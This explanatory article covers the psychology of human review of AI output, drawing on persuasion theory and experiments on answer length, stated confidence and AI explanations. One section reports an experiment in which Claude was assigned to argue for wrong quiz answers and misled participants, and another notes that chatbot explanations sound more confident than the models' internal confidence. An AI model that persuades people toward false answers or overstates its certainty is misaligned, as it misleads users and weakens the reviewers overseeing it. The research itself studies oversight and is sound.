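# Human review of AI output: keeping reviewers on the central route

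## Central and peripheral processing in the review of AI output

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. The reviewer must accept, reject or correct the system's answer or proposed action, as lawyers do with AI-drafted contracts and programmers do with machine-written code. The check is useful only if the reviewer can tell good output from bad, and psychologists know a fair amount about when people weigh what they read and when they go by appearances.

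Suppose a customer asks an insurer how long she has to cancel a policy, and an AI system drafts the reply. The draft is courteous and well laid out. It cites clause 14.2 for a thirty-day limit, but the limit in that clause is fourteen days. A reviewer who reads the clause will catch the mistake in a minute, while one who has forty more drafts waiting may well see a clause number and a confident tone and press "accept". Psychologists developed a theory of this difference in the 1970s and 1980s. Its best-known version is the elaboration likelihood model of Richard Petty and John Cacioppo.

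### The elaboration likelihood model

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to explain why decades of experiments on attitude change had produced contradictory results. An expert speaker sometimes won people over, sometimes made no difference and sometimes put them off. They proposed that the same speaker can influence listeners in different ways, depending on how hard the listeners are thinking.

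Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean the amount of careful thought a person gives to information that bears on an issue. Elaboration runs along a continuum. At the high end, which they call the central route, a person goes through each argument, compares it with what she already knows and forms her own view. At the low end, the peripheral route, she gives the content little thought and relies on a simple cue such as the speaker's credentials. A peripheral cue is any feature that can sway a judgment without the person weighing the content. In the insurance draft, the layout, the confident tone and the mere presence of a clause number can all act as cues.

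How much a person elaborates depends on motivation and ability, and she needs both. Motivation rises when the outcome affects her or when she feels responsible for the judgment. It also varies with need for cognition, a trait defined as the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on knowledge of the subject, freedom from distraction and a message clear enough to follow. A reviewer who wants to check the output but has no access to the policy document will probably rely on cues, much as a bored reviewer would.

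As elaboration increases and people scrutinise the arguments more, cues matter less relative to content. Most judgments fall somewhere between high and low elaboration, so both content and cues have some influence.

Petty and Cacioppo had speeches and advertisements in mind when they developed their model. In *The Acceptance of AI-based Recommendations*, Michels, Ochmann and colleagues (2022) proposed treating an AI system's recommendation as a similar persuasive message, and a later study of recruiters also builds on the model. Michels and colleagues offered hypotheses but no data, and wanted to find ways to get people to accept algorithmic advice. But a reviewer should accept advice when it is right and refuse it when it is wrong, so a measure that raises acceptance of both could easily do harm.

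### The 1981 exam experiment

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) is the classic demonstration of the two routes. In the study, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listened to a recorded speech arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. The students thought they were helping to rate tapes for broadcast on campus radio, as part of a policy review by the university's new chancellor.

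The experimenters varied three things independently, which gave eight groups. Half the students read that the chancellor wanted changes for the following year, so the exam could affect them personally, while the other half read that any change would come in ten years. Half were told that the speech drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and the rest that the report came from a class at a local high school. All the students heard the same voice on the tape. Half heard strong arguments, with statistics and data (exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities), and half heard weak ones, which relied on quotations and personal opinion (a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post). Both versions had eight arguments and were the same length.

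Afterwards the students rated the exam on several scales. The experimenters standardised the ratings and combined them into one attitude score, with higher scores meaning more favourable attitudes.

| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
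| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

A separate group of 18 students who heard no speech averaged −0.18.

Averaged across the cells, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 units among students who might have to sit the exam, while the expert label added about 0.1. Among students who would be long gone by then, the label added about 0.7 and strong arguments about 0.3. Both effects differed significantly between the two sets of students, though the difference for the source only narrowly met the 5 percent threshold (F(1, 137) = 3.92, against 6.05 for the arguments). With around eighteen students to a group, no single number in the table is very reliable.

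The students also had four minutes to write down every argument they could remember. Those facing the exam remembered no more than those who weren't, and how much a student remembered barely correlated with how much they agreed. The students not facing the exam had evidently heard the arguments and could repeat them, but hadn't let the quality of the arguments decide whether they agreed. A reviewer may likewise be able to summarise an AI answer accurately without having judged it.

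### Why this pattern identifies the route

We can't observe directly which route a person takes, or infer it from her verdict alone. In the table, students who heard strong arguments from the Carnegie Commission favoured the exam whether it was near or far off. According to the model, some were persuaded by the evidence and others by the professor's authority. To tell the two routes apart, an experimenter has to vary the content and the cue separately and see which one changes the judgment. If the judgment changes with the quality of the arguments, the person must have thought about them.

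This is why Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments constant. An earlier experiment had compared speeches containing two arguments with speeches containing six, and they objected that a listener can notice a speech has many arguments without evaluating any of them.

The same design works for AI review. Reviewers see right and wrong answers with equal polish, and then plain and polished versions of the same answer. Whether their acceptance depends on correctness or polish shows whether they are weighing content. Unlike this test, the 1981 experiment classed arguments as "strong" because listeners in a pretest had mostly favourable thoughts about them, whether or not they were true. A false AI explanation that most people find convincing would count as a strong argument by that standard. A reviewer on the central route is thinking about the content but can still get it wrong.

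The exam experiment manipulated motivation. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a 1976 experiment in which Petty, Wells and Brock manipulated ability. Students listened to either a strong or a weak case for halving tuition while noting where an X appeared on a screen. When the X flashed every fifteen seconds, students agreed with the proposal if the arguments were strong and not if they were weak. When it flashed every five seconds, argument strength no longer affected whether they agreed. Distraction raised agreement with the weak case and lowered agreement with the strong one because students lost the ability to tell the two apart, rather than simply becoming more gullible.

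Later evidence mostly supports the model, though some effects are smaller. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the 1981 pattern again using a magazine advertisement endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The evidence on personality is weaker. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, tested whether argument quality matters more to people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. Their 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but the trait made no reliable difference. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*. Petty and two co-authors then revised the procedure and found the effect. Researchers at nine sites repeated the revised version with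 1,219 participants and also found the effect, but it was much smaller (f² = 0.025), according to *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*. Hiring people who enjoy thinking therefore probably won't solve an organisation's review problem.

### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken (1980) independently developed a similar theory in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. Her systematic processing corresponds roughly to the central route and her heuristic processing to the peripheral one. In heuristic processing, a cue calls up a rule of thumb the person has learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right" or "a long argument is a strong argument".

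Chaiken's model also explains when people stop thinking. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) distinguishes the confidence a person has in a judgment from the confidence she wants, which is called the sufficiency threshold. She starts with rules of thumb that take little effort, and stops if they bring her confidence up to the threshold. If they don't, and she has the time and knowledge, she examines the content until her confidence reaches it.

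Reviewers stop processing when they feel confident enough, even if they are wrong. This is a good explanation of why polished output is risky. The tidy insurance draft raises the reviewer's confidence before she has checked anything, so she stops and doesn't read clause 14.2. One can keep her going by raising the level of confidence she wants, for instance by making the decision matter more to her, or by lowering the confidence she has by giving her a reason for doubt. Maheswaran and Chaiken found evidence for both. Participants who thought the task important processed the message carefully in every condition, while those who thought it unimportant did so only when the message clashed with what they had been led to expect.

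Chaiken's model also allows both kinds of processing at once, with three possible results. Careful thought can override the rule of thumb, their effects can add up when they agree, or the rule of thumb can bias the careful thought. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, produced all three with a fictitious telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a product description that supposedly came from either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart promotional pamphlet. The description made a strong case, a weak case or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants believed their opinion would matter a lot and the machine would go on sale in their area, while others believed their opinion hardly counted and it would be sold elsewhere.

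Participants who thought their opinion hardly counted followed the source and ignored the arguments. Those who thought it mattered followed the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. The source had an additional influence on them when it agreed with the arguments, but when the two conflicted, they followed the arguments. When the description was ambiguous, they thought hard about the product, but the source biased their thoughts. They judged the same mixed evidence more favorably if they believed it came from *Consumer Reports*.

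This is the most worrying result in the older literature for AI review. Motivating reviewers should work well when anyone who looks at an answer can tell whether it is right. But when the evidence is ambiguous, a motivated reviewer may let the system's reputation influence how she interprets it and still be convinced that she has checked the answer.

### Fast and slow thinking

Both models belong to a family of theories that contrast fast, automatic thinking with slow, deliberate thinking. Chaiken and Ledgerwood treat these theories as having a common core. Petty and Cacioppo are warier of equating their routes with fast and slow thinking. In their example, a student who hasn't studied for a multiple-choice test reasons that the first option is seldom correct and that the third has come up twice already, so he should try the second. His thinking is deliberate, but he is on the peripheral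 route because none of it concerns the subject of the test.

A reviewer can also think slowly about peripheral cues. She can spend ten minutes considering whether the draft is worded confidently, whether the system usually does well on cancellations and whether a colleague passed something similar last week, without ever opening the policy. The central route depends on what she thinks about, so neither the time she takes nor the effort she reports proves that she has checked the answer.

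### Limits of the two-route account

Reviewers cannot permanently sort the features of an AI answer into "content" and "cues". Petty and Cacioppo say that any variable can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much and in what direction a person thinks. An attractive person in an advertisement is a cue if the product is a computer and arguably evidence if the product is a face cream. Similarly, clean formatting is irrelevant to whether the customer has fourteen days or thirty, but it is part of what the reviewer should judge when the task is to produce a letter the customer can understand. Content can also affect how people judge its source. In the 1981 experiment, students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications 7.6 out of 11, compared with 4.9 among those who heard weak arguments, a larger difference than the Carnegie label itself made.

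Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, go further and deny that there are two routes. Suppose Dr. Smith, an environmental specialist, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener already believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be banned, so Smith's claim about freon leads her to conclude that freon should be banned. Another listener has no view about ozone but believes that experts are right, so Smith's expertise leads him to the same conclusion. Both have combined an if-then belief with a piece of evidence. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that cues and arguments may differ in degree but persuade through the same process. A cue can be long and complicated, and an argument can be short. When the two are equally long, difficult and relevant, the listener's motivation and mental capacity should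 affect their influence equally.

The article drew fifteen published commentaries, including some from Petty's and Chaiken's camps, and Kruglanski and Thompson replied in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). A later comparison, *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, favors the two-route model and finds nothing that the single-route theory explains and the two-route model can't. People who design review workflows don't need to settle the disagreement, because both sides expect a hurried or indifferent reviewer to act on whatever evidence is easiest to take in. But the single-route theory suggests a remedy that is easy to overlook when thinking in terms of two routes, which is to make the decisive evidence as easy to take in as the draft's polish. For example, a reviewer can check clause 14.2 at a glance if it appears on the screen next to the draft.

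Careful thought can also be biased from the start. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, where people judge arguments on their merits, from biased elaboration, where existing attitudes or knowledge favour one side. Recent evidence suggests that this bias can be large. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments in which prior beliefs affected participants' judgments of arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. A related study, listed as a successful replication in FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, also found that people preferred arguments that matched their beliefs. The bias is probably stronger in politics than in most subjects, but reviewers have beliefs too, and they are least likely to question a wrong AI answer when it confirms what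 they already thought.

Lack of knowledge is a harder limit to overcome. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject and can't look it up fails on either route. On the peripheral route she judges the output by its polish, and on the central route she thinks hard about claims she can't test. Telling her to be more careful won't help much, because she lacks the ability to evaluate the claims.

Finally, some cues are good ones. People keep using the rule that experts are usually right because it is generally true. Chaiken describes a trade-off between the two modes, in which rules of thumb save effort but are somewhat less reliable, so it makes sense to use them when little is at stake. People can also tell better cues from worse when they care to. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which students learned of a poll showing that 80 percent of their peers either supported or opposed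 a new exam policy. The poll had surveyed either ten students or a thousand, and participants gave the larger poll more weight only if the policy would affect them.

A reviewer may be behaving sensibly in accepting answers without close checking from a system with a long and good record on that exact type of question. Relying on polish is harder to defend. In human work, clear and orderly text used to be some evidence of care, since both took effort. A language model writes fluently whether or not it has the facts right, so its fluency can't help a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones.

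### Overreliance, underreliance and discrimination

Reviewers can err by accepting AI output that is wrong (overreliance) or by rejecting output that is right (underreliance). Chaiken pointed out in 1980 that relying too much on simple rules can increase both kinds of error. For example, a reviewer who judges output by how polished it is will accept well-written mistakes and reject accurate drafts that are clumsily written.

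Automation bias, a narrower idea than overreliance, means using an automated system's advice as a substitute for looking at the evidence. It often leads to overreliance, but a reviewer can also overrely on a system without it, by accepting a wrong answer after studying it closely and finding the reasoning persuasive. That reviewer needs a different kind of help.

A reviewer's most important quality is discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong. It is easy to confuse with strictness. In an invented example, two reviewers check 100 AI answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Reviewer A accepts 95 percent of the right answers and 85 percent of the wrong ones, while Reviewer B accepts 90 percent and 30 percent.

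| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that pass (overreliance) | 17 | 6 |
| Right answers lost (underreliance) | 4 | 8 |
| Total accepted | 93 | 78 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 79 | 86 |

Reviewer A made 79 correct decisions, one fewer than if A had accepted every answer unread, because A caught three errors but rejected four good answers. Of the answers A accepted, 18 percent were wrong, only slightly below the 20 percent in the original set. For B, the figure was 8 percent.

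The simplest measure of discrimination is the gap between the two acceptance rates, which is 10 percentage points for A and 60 for B. Psychologists often use d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each rate to a z-score on the normal curve before subtracting. d′ is about 0.6 for A and 1.8 for B. It is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

B also accepts fewer answers overall than A, but rejecting more answers only helps if the reviewer picks out the wrong ones. Someone who accepted 78 answers at random, the same total as B, would on average still pass about 16 wrong answers and reject about 18 right ones. A manager who saw only the totals might miss this and conclude that A should just reject more.

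Compared with A, B stops eleven more errors but loses four more good answers, so B is still not better for every purpose. If losing a good answer is more than 2.75 times as bad as letting an error through, A is the better reviewer despite its poor discrimination. B is clearly better for an insurer that can redraft a letter in a few minutes but may have to honour a wrong cancellation date.

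## Answer length and expressed confidence: experiments on trust in chatbot answers

A reviewer can see how long an AI answer is and how certain it sounds before checking its claims. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much these two features change people's trust in an answer, and whether the change helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

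The 301 participants, all living in the United States, each read 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, had answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history. The third, GPT-4o mini, had answered trivia questions in a few words. All three models are now several generations old.

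Of the participants, 122 saw default explanations, which the models wrote when the researchers simply asked them to explain their answers. The other 179 saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". It was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or just the statement of certainty and the answer (about nine words). Each question appeared about equally often in each version, so a right answer was as likely as a wrong one to come with wording that expressed doubt.

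Steyvers and colleagues also recorded each model's own confidence, which participants never saw. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability of the letter the model had chosen. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true".

### Calibration error and AUC

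Steyvers and colleagues judged both sets of numbers, the models' and the participants', by two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) shows how far confidence lies from actual accuracy. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

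Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the average confidence in the bin and accₘ is the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a reviewer gives ten drafts a 90 percent chance of being right, and seven of them are. She gives another ten a 60 percent chance, and six are. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so her calibration error is 0.1.

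AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination. One pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher rating:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating) / (right answers × wrong answers)

If a reviewer rates two right answers at 90 and 60 percent and two wrong ones at 70 and 40, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so her AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and rating every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

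A person can have good calibration and a poor AUC, or the reverse. If 55 percent of the answers in a set are right, someone who rates every answer at 55 percent has no calibration error, but her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Rating every right answer at 99 percent and every wrong one at 98 gives a perfect AUC and terrible calibration. For a reviewer who has to accept or reject answers, poor calibration is much easier to fix than a poor AUC, because she only has to move her cut-off.

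### Trust in default explanations

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

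People who read the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. If ratings follow normal curves of equal spread, their AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, half that of the careless Reviewer A in the earlier example. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, so the explanations did not convey information that was available inside the model. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better than the others at judging which answers were right.

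The calibration figures call for more caution because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions evenly across the range of model confidence, which meant including many more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85 percent of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63 percent of those in the experiment, and the other two models got about half right. People who expected a chatbot to do as well as it normally does would look overconfident on these questions. That expectation can't explain their poor AUC, though, since AUC depends only on the order of the ratings.

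Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the explanations sounded so much more confident than the models' internal numbers. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. The same preference also affects public votes between chatbots. The other is that once a model has selected an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer.

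### Length and the number of arguments

Participants rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be right than answers with short ones, and rated answers with only a statement of certainty lowest. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their mean AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Both figures are lower than for default explanations, probably because the confident and doubtful wordings were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

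Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a cue. They cite Petty and Cacioppo's *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), an experiment similar to the pair's 1981 exam study, except that students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Students who would never be affected by the exam agreed more when there were nine arguments, and the quality of the arguments made little difference to them. Students who might have to take the exam responded to quality, so additional strong arguments persuaded them more and additional weak ones persuaded them less. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite the result as evidence that people use the rule of thumb that a long argument is a strong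 one.

Petty (2020), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, describes a second experiment from the 1984 article, in which students read about a proposed rise in tuition fees at either their own university or a distant one. Some read three strong arguments, some three weak ones and some all six. Students whose own fees were at stake judged the arguments on their merits, while the others counted them and made what Petty calls the simple inference that "More is Better". A model asked for a fuller explanation can likewise add weak points to strong ones, and a reviewer who counts points will be more impressed by the result.

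The number of arguments doesn't always act as a cue, however. In Chaiken's 1980 experiments, six arguments persuaded more students than two did, but only among those who expected to discuss the topic later. Presumably those students were reading the arguments and found six good reasons more convincing than two.

The AI experiment is less conclusive than the 1984 one about whether people used length as a cue, because nobody varied how much participants cared. Some may have skimmed and judged the answers by length. Others may have read every line and found the reasoning plausible because they didn't know enough physics to see the errors. Both groups would trust longer answers more without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only the skimmers would gain much from an incentive to read carefully.

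### A possible middle length

A smaller study, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that length did affect how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers gave 24 working professionals 15 items from an adapted version of the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Each item came with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and participants judged whether the output was correct. Eight outputs were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning unchanged.

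Participants caught an estimated 54 percent of the errors in medium-length outputs, 31 percent in long ones and 25 percent in short ones. They accepted between 71 and 81 percent of the correct outputs at all three lengths. The acceptance rate was therefore about 35 percentage points higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones at medium length and 10 points higher for long outputs, but 4 points lower for short ones.

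These numbers can't support a rule about how long an AI answer should be. Friedman and colleagues took outputs GPT-5 had already produced, which ran from 42 to 150 words, and divided them into thirds by length instead of setting the lengths in advance. The seven wrong outputs averaged only two or three per group, so the pattern could have arisen just because the errors in the medium group happened to be easier to spot. The estimates are also very imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of 36 to 71 percent for medium outputs and 17 to 49 percent for long ones. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the statistical model the researchers describe allows for differences between questions but not between participants, each of whom made 15 judgments.

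Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, showed different people explanations of different lengths for the same questions, with 179 participants in that part of the study. Their finding that length makes no difference to how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones deserves more weight, although the explanations came from older models and participants judged factual answers rather than logic.

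Friedman and colleagues show convincingly that people miss errors in a newer model's output even when they need no outside knowledge to spot that the conclusion contradicts the reasoning above it. Some participants did notice, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine but "then there is a switch at the end". More often, people deferred to the conclusion. Separating the reasoning from the conclusion on the screen, as the researchers suggest, might make such contradictions easier to see, though they didn't test it.

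### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Stated confidence strongly affected trust in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. With all three models, people trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, those that began "I am somewhat sure" less, and those that began "I am not sure" least. Since wording affects trust this much, matching it to the model's actual confidence ought to help.

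Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation. They had already collected ratings of answers in every wording, so they kept only those where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was 0.65 or less, "I am somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "I am sure" above that. People's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models (last column of the table).

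The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was about 0.65 and calibration error 0.20, still better than with default explanations. The results could also be questioned because asking a model to be unsure can change the content of its explanation as well as the tone. For one physics question, the short "not sure" version gave a false reason for doubting the right answer and then named a different option as correct. But results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain.

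Matched wording helped participants tell which answers to doubt, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to correct the model. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants chose their own. They agreed with the model 82 percent of the time and were right about as often as it was (51 percent against 52 for GPT-3.5, and 45 against 47 for PaLM 2). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's rejected answers were right 39 percent of the time.

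The insurance reviewer is in a better position because she can open the policy. A well-placed "I am not sure" would give her a reason to read clause 14.2. The experiment left out this step, so its disappointing result on accuracy is weak evidence about reviewers who can look things up.

### Confident persuaders and the confidence heuristic

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports quiz experiments in which the confident text was sometimes deliberately misleading. People answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, 354 of them chatted with a human persuader, 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when they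 succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed the persuader towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People working alone got 70 percent right. Accuracy fell to 55 percent when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62 percent when a human did. The gap between compliance with truthful and deceptive persuaders was smaller for Claude (43 points against 50), partly because compliance with truthful persuaders was already close to its ceiling. The d′ values calculated from these averages are nearly equal, at about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for the humans. Claude therefore mainly made people accept more answers, right or wrong, as a persuasive style would if it carried no information about correctness.

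Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the chats that might explain Claude's advantage. Claude used fewer hedges such as "maybe" and more words of extreme certainty such as "absolutely" and "completely". Statistically, the extreme words accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 7-to-8-point advantage, and the lack of hedges accounted for none of it. The researchers connect this with the confidence heuristic, people's tendency to assume that a confident speaker knows the subject.

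The evidence for that link is suggestive at best, because nobody assigned the wording at random. Claude's messages were about five times as long as the humans', and length may account for more of the advantage than confident words do. The estimated contribution of length was larger, but so uncertain that it could be zero. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used extreme words more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. The wording experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is much better evidence that confident language raises trust.

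More encouragingly, compliance with Claude's wrong suggestions fell over the ten questions, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or some 14 points between the first and the last. Compliance with its right suggestions did not fall significantly, and neither did compliance with human persuaders. After a participant had stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance with Claude dropped from 73 to 60 percent. Some of that drop could be because the participants who had this experience knew more, which made them harder to mislead. But the same comparison showed almost no change for human persuaders, so participants seem to have learned to discount Claude in particular.

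Earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite found the same reversal among humans. Confident speakers lost their advantage once others learned that they had been wrong. This correction depends on people noticing the errors. In the quiz, about half of the persuasion attempts pointed to the wrong answer, and people often knew enough to recognise it. A reviewer of a system that is right nineteen times out of twenty has far fewer errors to learn from, and she learns nothing from the ones she misses.

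### When stated confidence is a useful signal

Hedged wording alone may only make people warier of all answers, right or wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants answered questions with a language model's help, and some of them saw information about how uncertain the model was. A display of uncertainty about the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. A display of uncertainty about the relations between the answer's parts lowered it to 3.96, and a word-by-word display made no significant difference. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but none of the displays significantly widened that difference, so the lower confidence would not help someone find the errors.

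*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with a system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. Participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar. If a system is right on 80 percent of the answers it marks "80 percent", the score is accurate but doesn't show which answers are wrong.

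A reviewer can still use such a signal. In an invented example, an insurer's system marks 60 of 100 draft letters "sure", of which 57 are right, and 40 "not sure", of which 24 are right. These marks have an AUC of about 0.77 (counting ties as half), close to that of the models' own confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. A reviewer who rejects every "not sure" letter stops 16 of the 19 errors but also discards 24 correct letters. A reviewer who checks those 40 letters against the policy can stop the same 16 errors and keep the correct letters.

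Used this way, stated confidence shows the reviewer where to look, but she still judges the drafts on their content. If she only follows the marks, she adds nothing, because software could sort the drafts by confidence without her. Specific marks also work better, because a general warning that a letter may contain mistakes leaves her to search all of it, while a flag on the thirty-day limit directs her to that clause. *U-Lens* (2026) addresses this problem for long answers, where users have to find the uncertain passage before they can evaluate it.

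The three wrong drafts marked "sure" remain. They are the most likely to reach customers, and the reviewer can find them only by also opening the policy for some of the drafts that look safe.

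## Written explanations: a field experiment on screening innovation proposals

An AI system can give a reviewer reasons as well as an answer. Reasons ought to help anyone on the central route, who can weigh them. Wright (2026) notes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that regulators want them and vendors advertise them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment to test whether they help. They worked with MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that connects social entrepreneurs with funding.

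MIT Solve received more than 2,200 applications in 2024. Its staff usually reject about half in a first screening, using five criteria. The application must be complete and intelligible, the product must have reached at least the prototype stage, it must address the challenge's question, and it must rely on technology. Last, it must be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Regular screeners told the researchers that they consider the first and last criteria subjective and the other three objective.

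### The design and its effect on agreement

The researchers picked 48 proposals at random from the 531 entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 examples of MIT Solve's past decisions and had it judge each proposal on the five criteria. For each criterion the model wrote about 200 words of reasons and estimated the chance that the proposal met it. The researchers treated anything below 75 percent as a fail, a cut-off they admit was somewhat arbitrary. On that basis the AI passed 20 proposals and rejected 28.

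Of the 228 evaluators, 72 were staff, judges or other affiliates of MIT Solve. The other 156 were students and recent graduates, so Wright's description of all 228 as experienced is wrong. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI verdict, the verdict alone, or the verdict with its written reasons. They could always see the full application, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each one. They made 3,002 decisions in total.

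| | No AI verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI, all proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI passed the proposal | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI rejected it on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement when the AI rejected it on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The first column shows how often people who never saw the AI's verdicts happened to agree with them. Seeing a verdict without reasons raised agreement by 19 points, and adding the reasons raised it by only 2 more on average. But when the AI rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, its reasons persuaded another 12 percent of evaluators to reject it too, while they made no significant difference when it rejected a proposal on a factual criterion.

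An evaluator can check the application to see whether a prototype exists, but can't look up whether the proposal is "good enough". Similarly, in Chaiken and Maheswaran's answering machine experiment, the source biased careful readers only when the description was ambiguous. Expertise gave little protection. When the AI recommended rejection, its verdicts and reasons influenced MIT Solve's staff and judges about as much as the students.

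### Whether the decisions were better

More agreement with the AI is an improvement only if the AI is right. The newest version of the study therefore compares the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. TECHNIS, a research group on innovation, published the abstract of this version for a talk in November 2026. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article about the study by the consultancy Okoone, the panel had four members. Their opinion of whether a proposal should advance counted as the right answer. This is a reasonable standard for a first screening, but nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded.

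When the AI gave only a verdict, evaluators' decisions were closer to the panel's than they were without AI. When it also gave reasons, evaluators followed its verdicts more often, but their decisions were no closer to the panel's than without AI. They were especially willing to follow recommendations to reject, so they rejected many more proposals that the panel wanted to keep.

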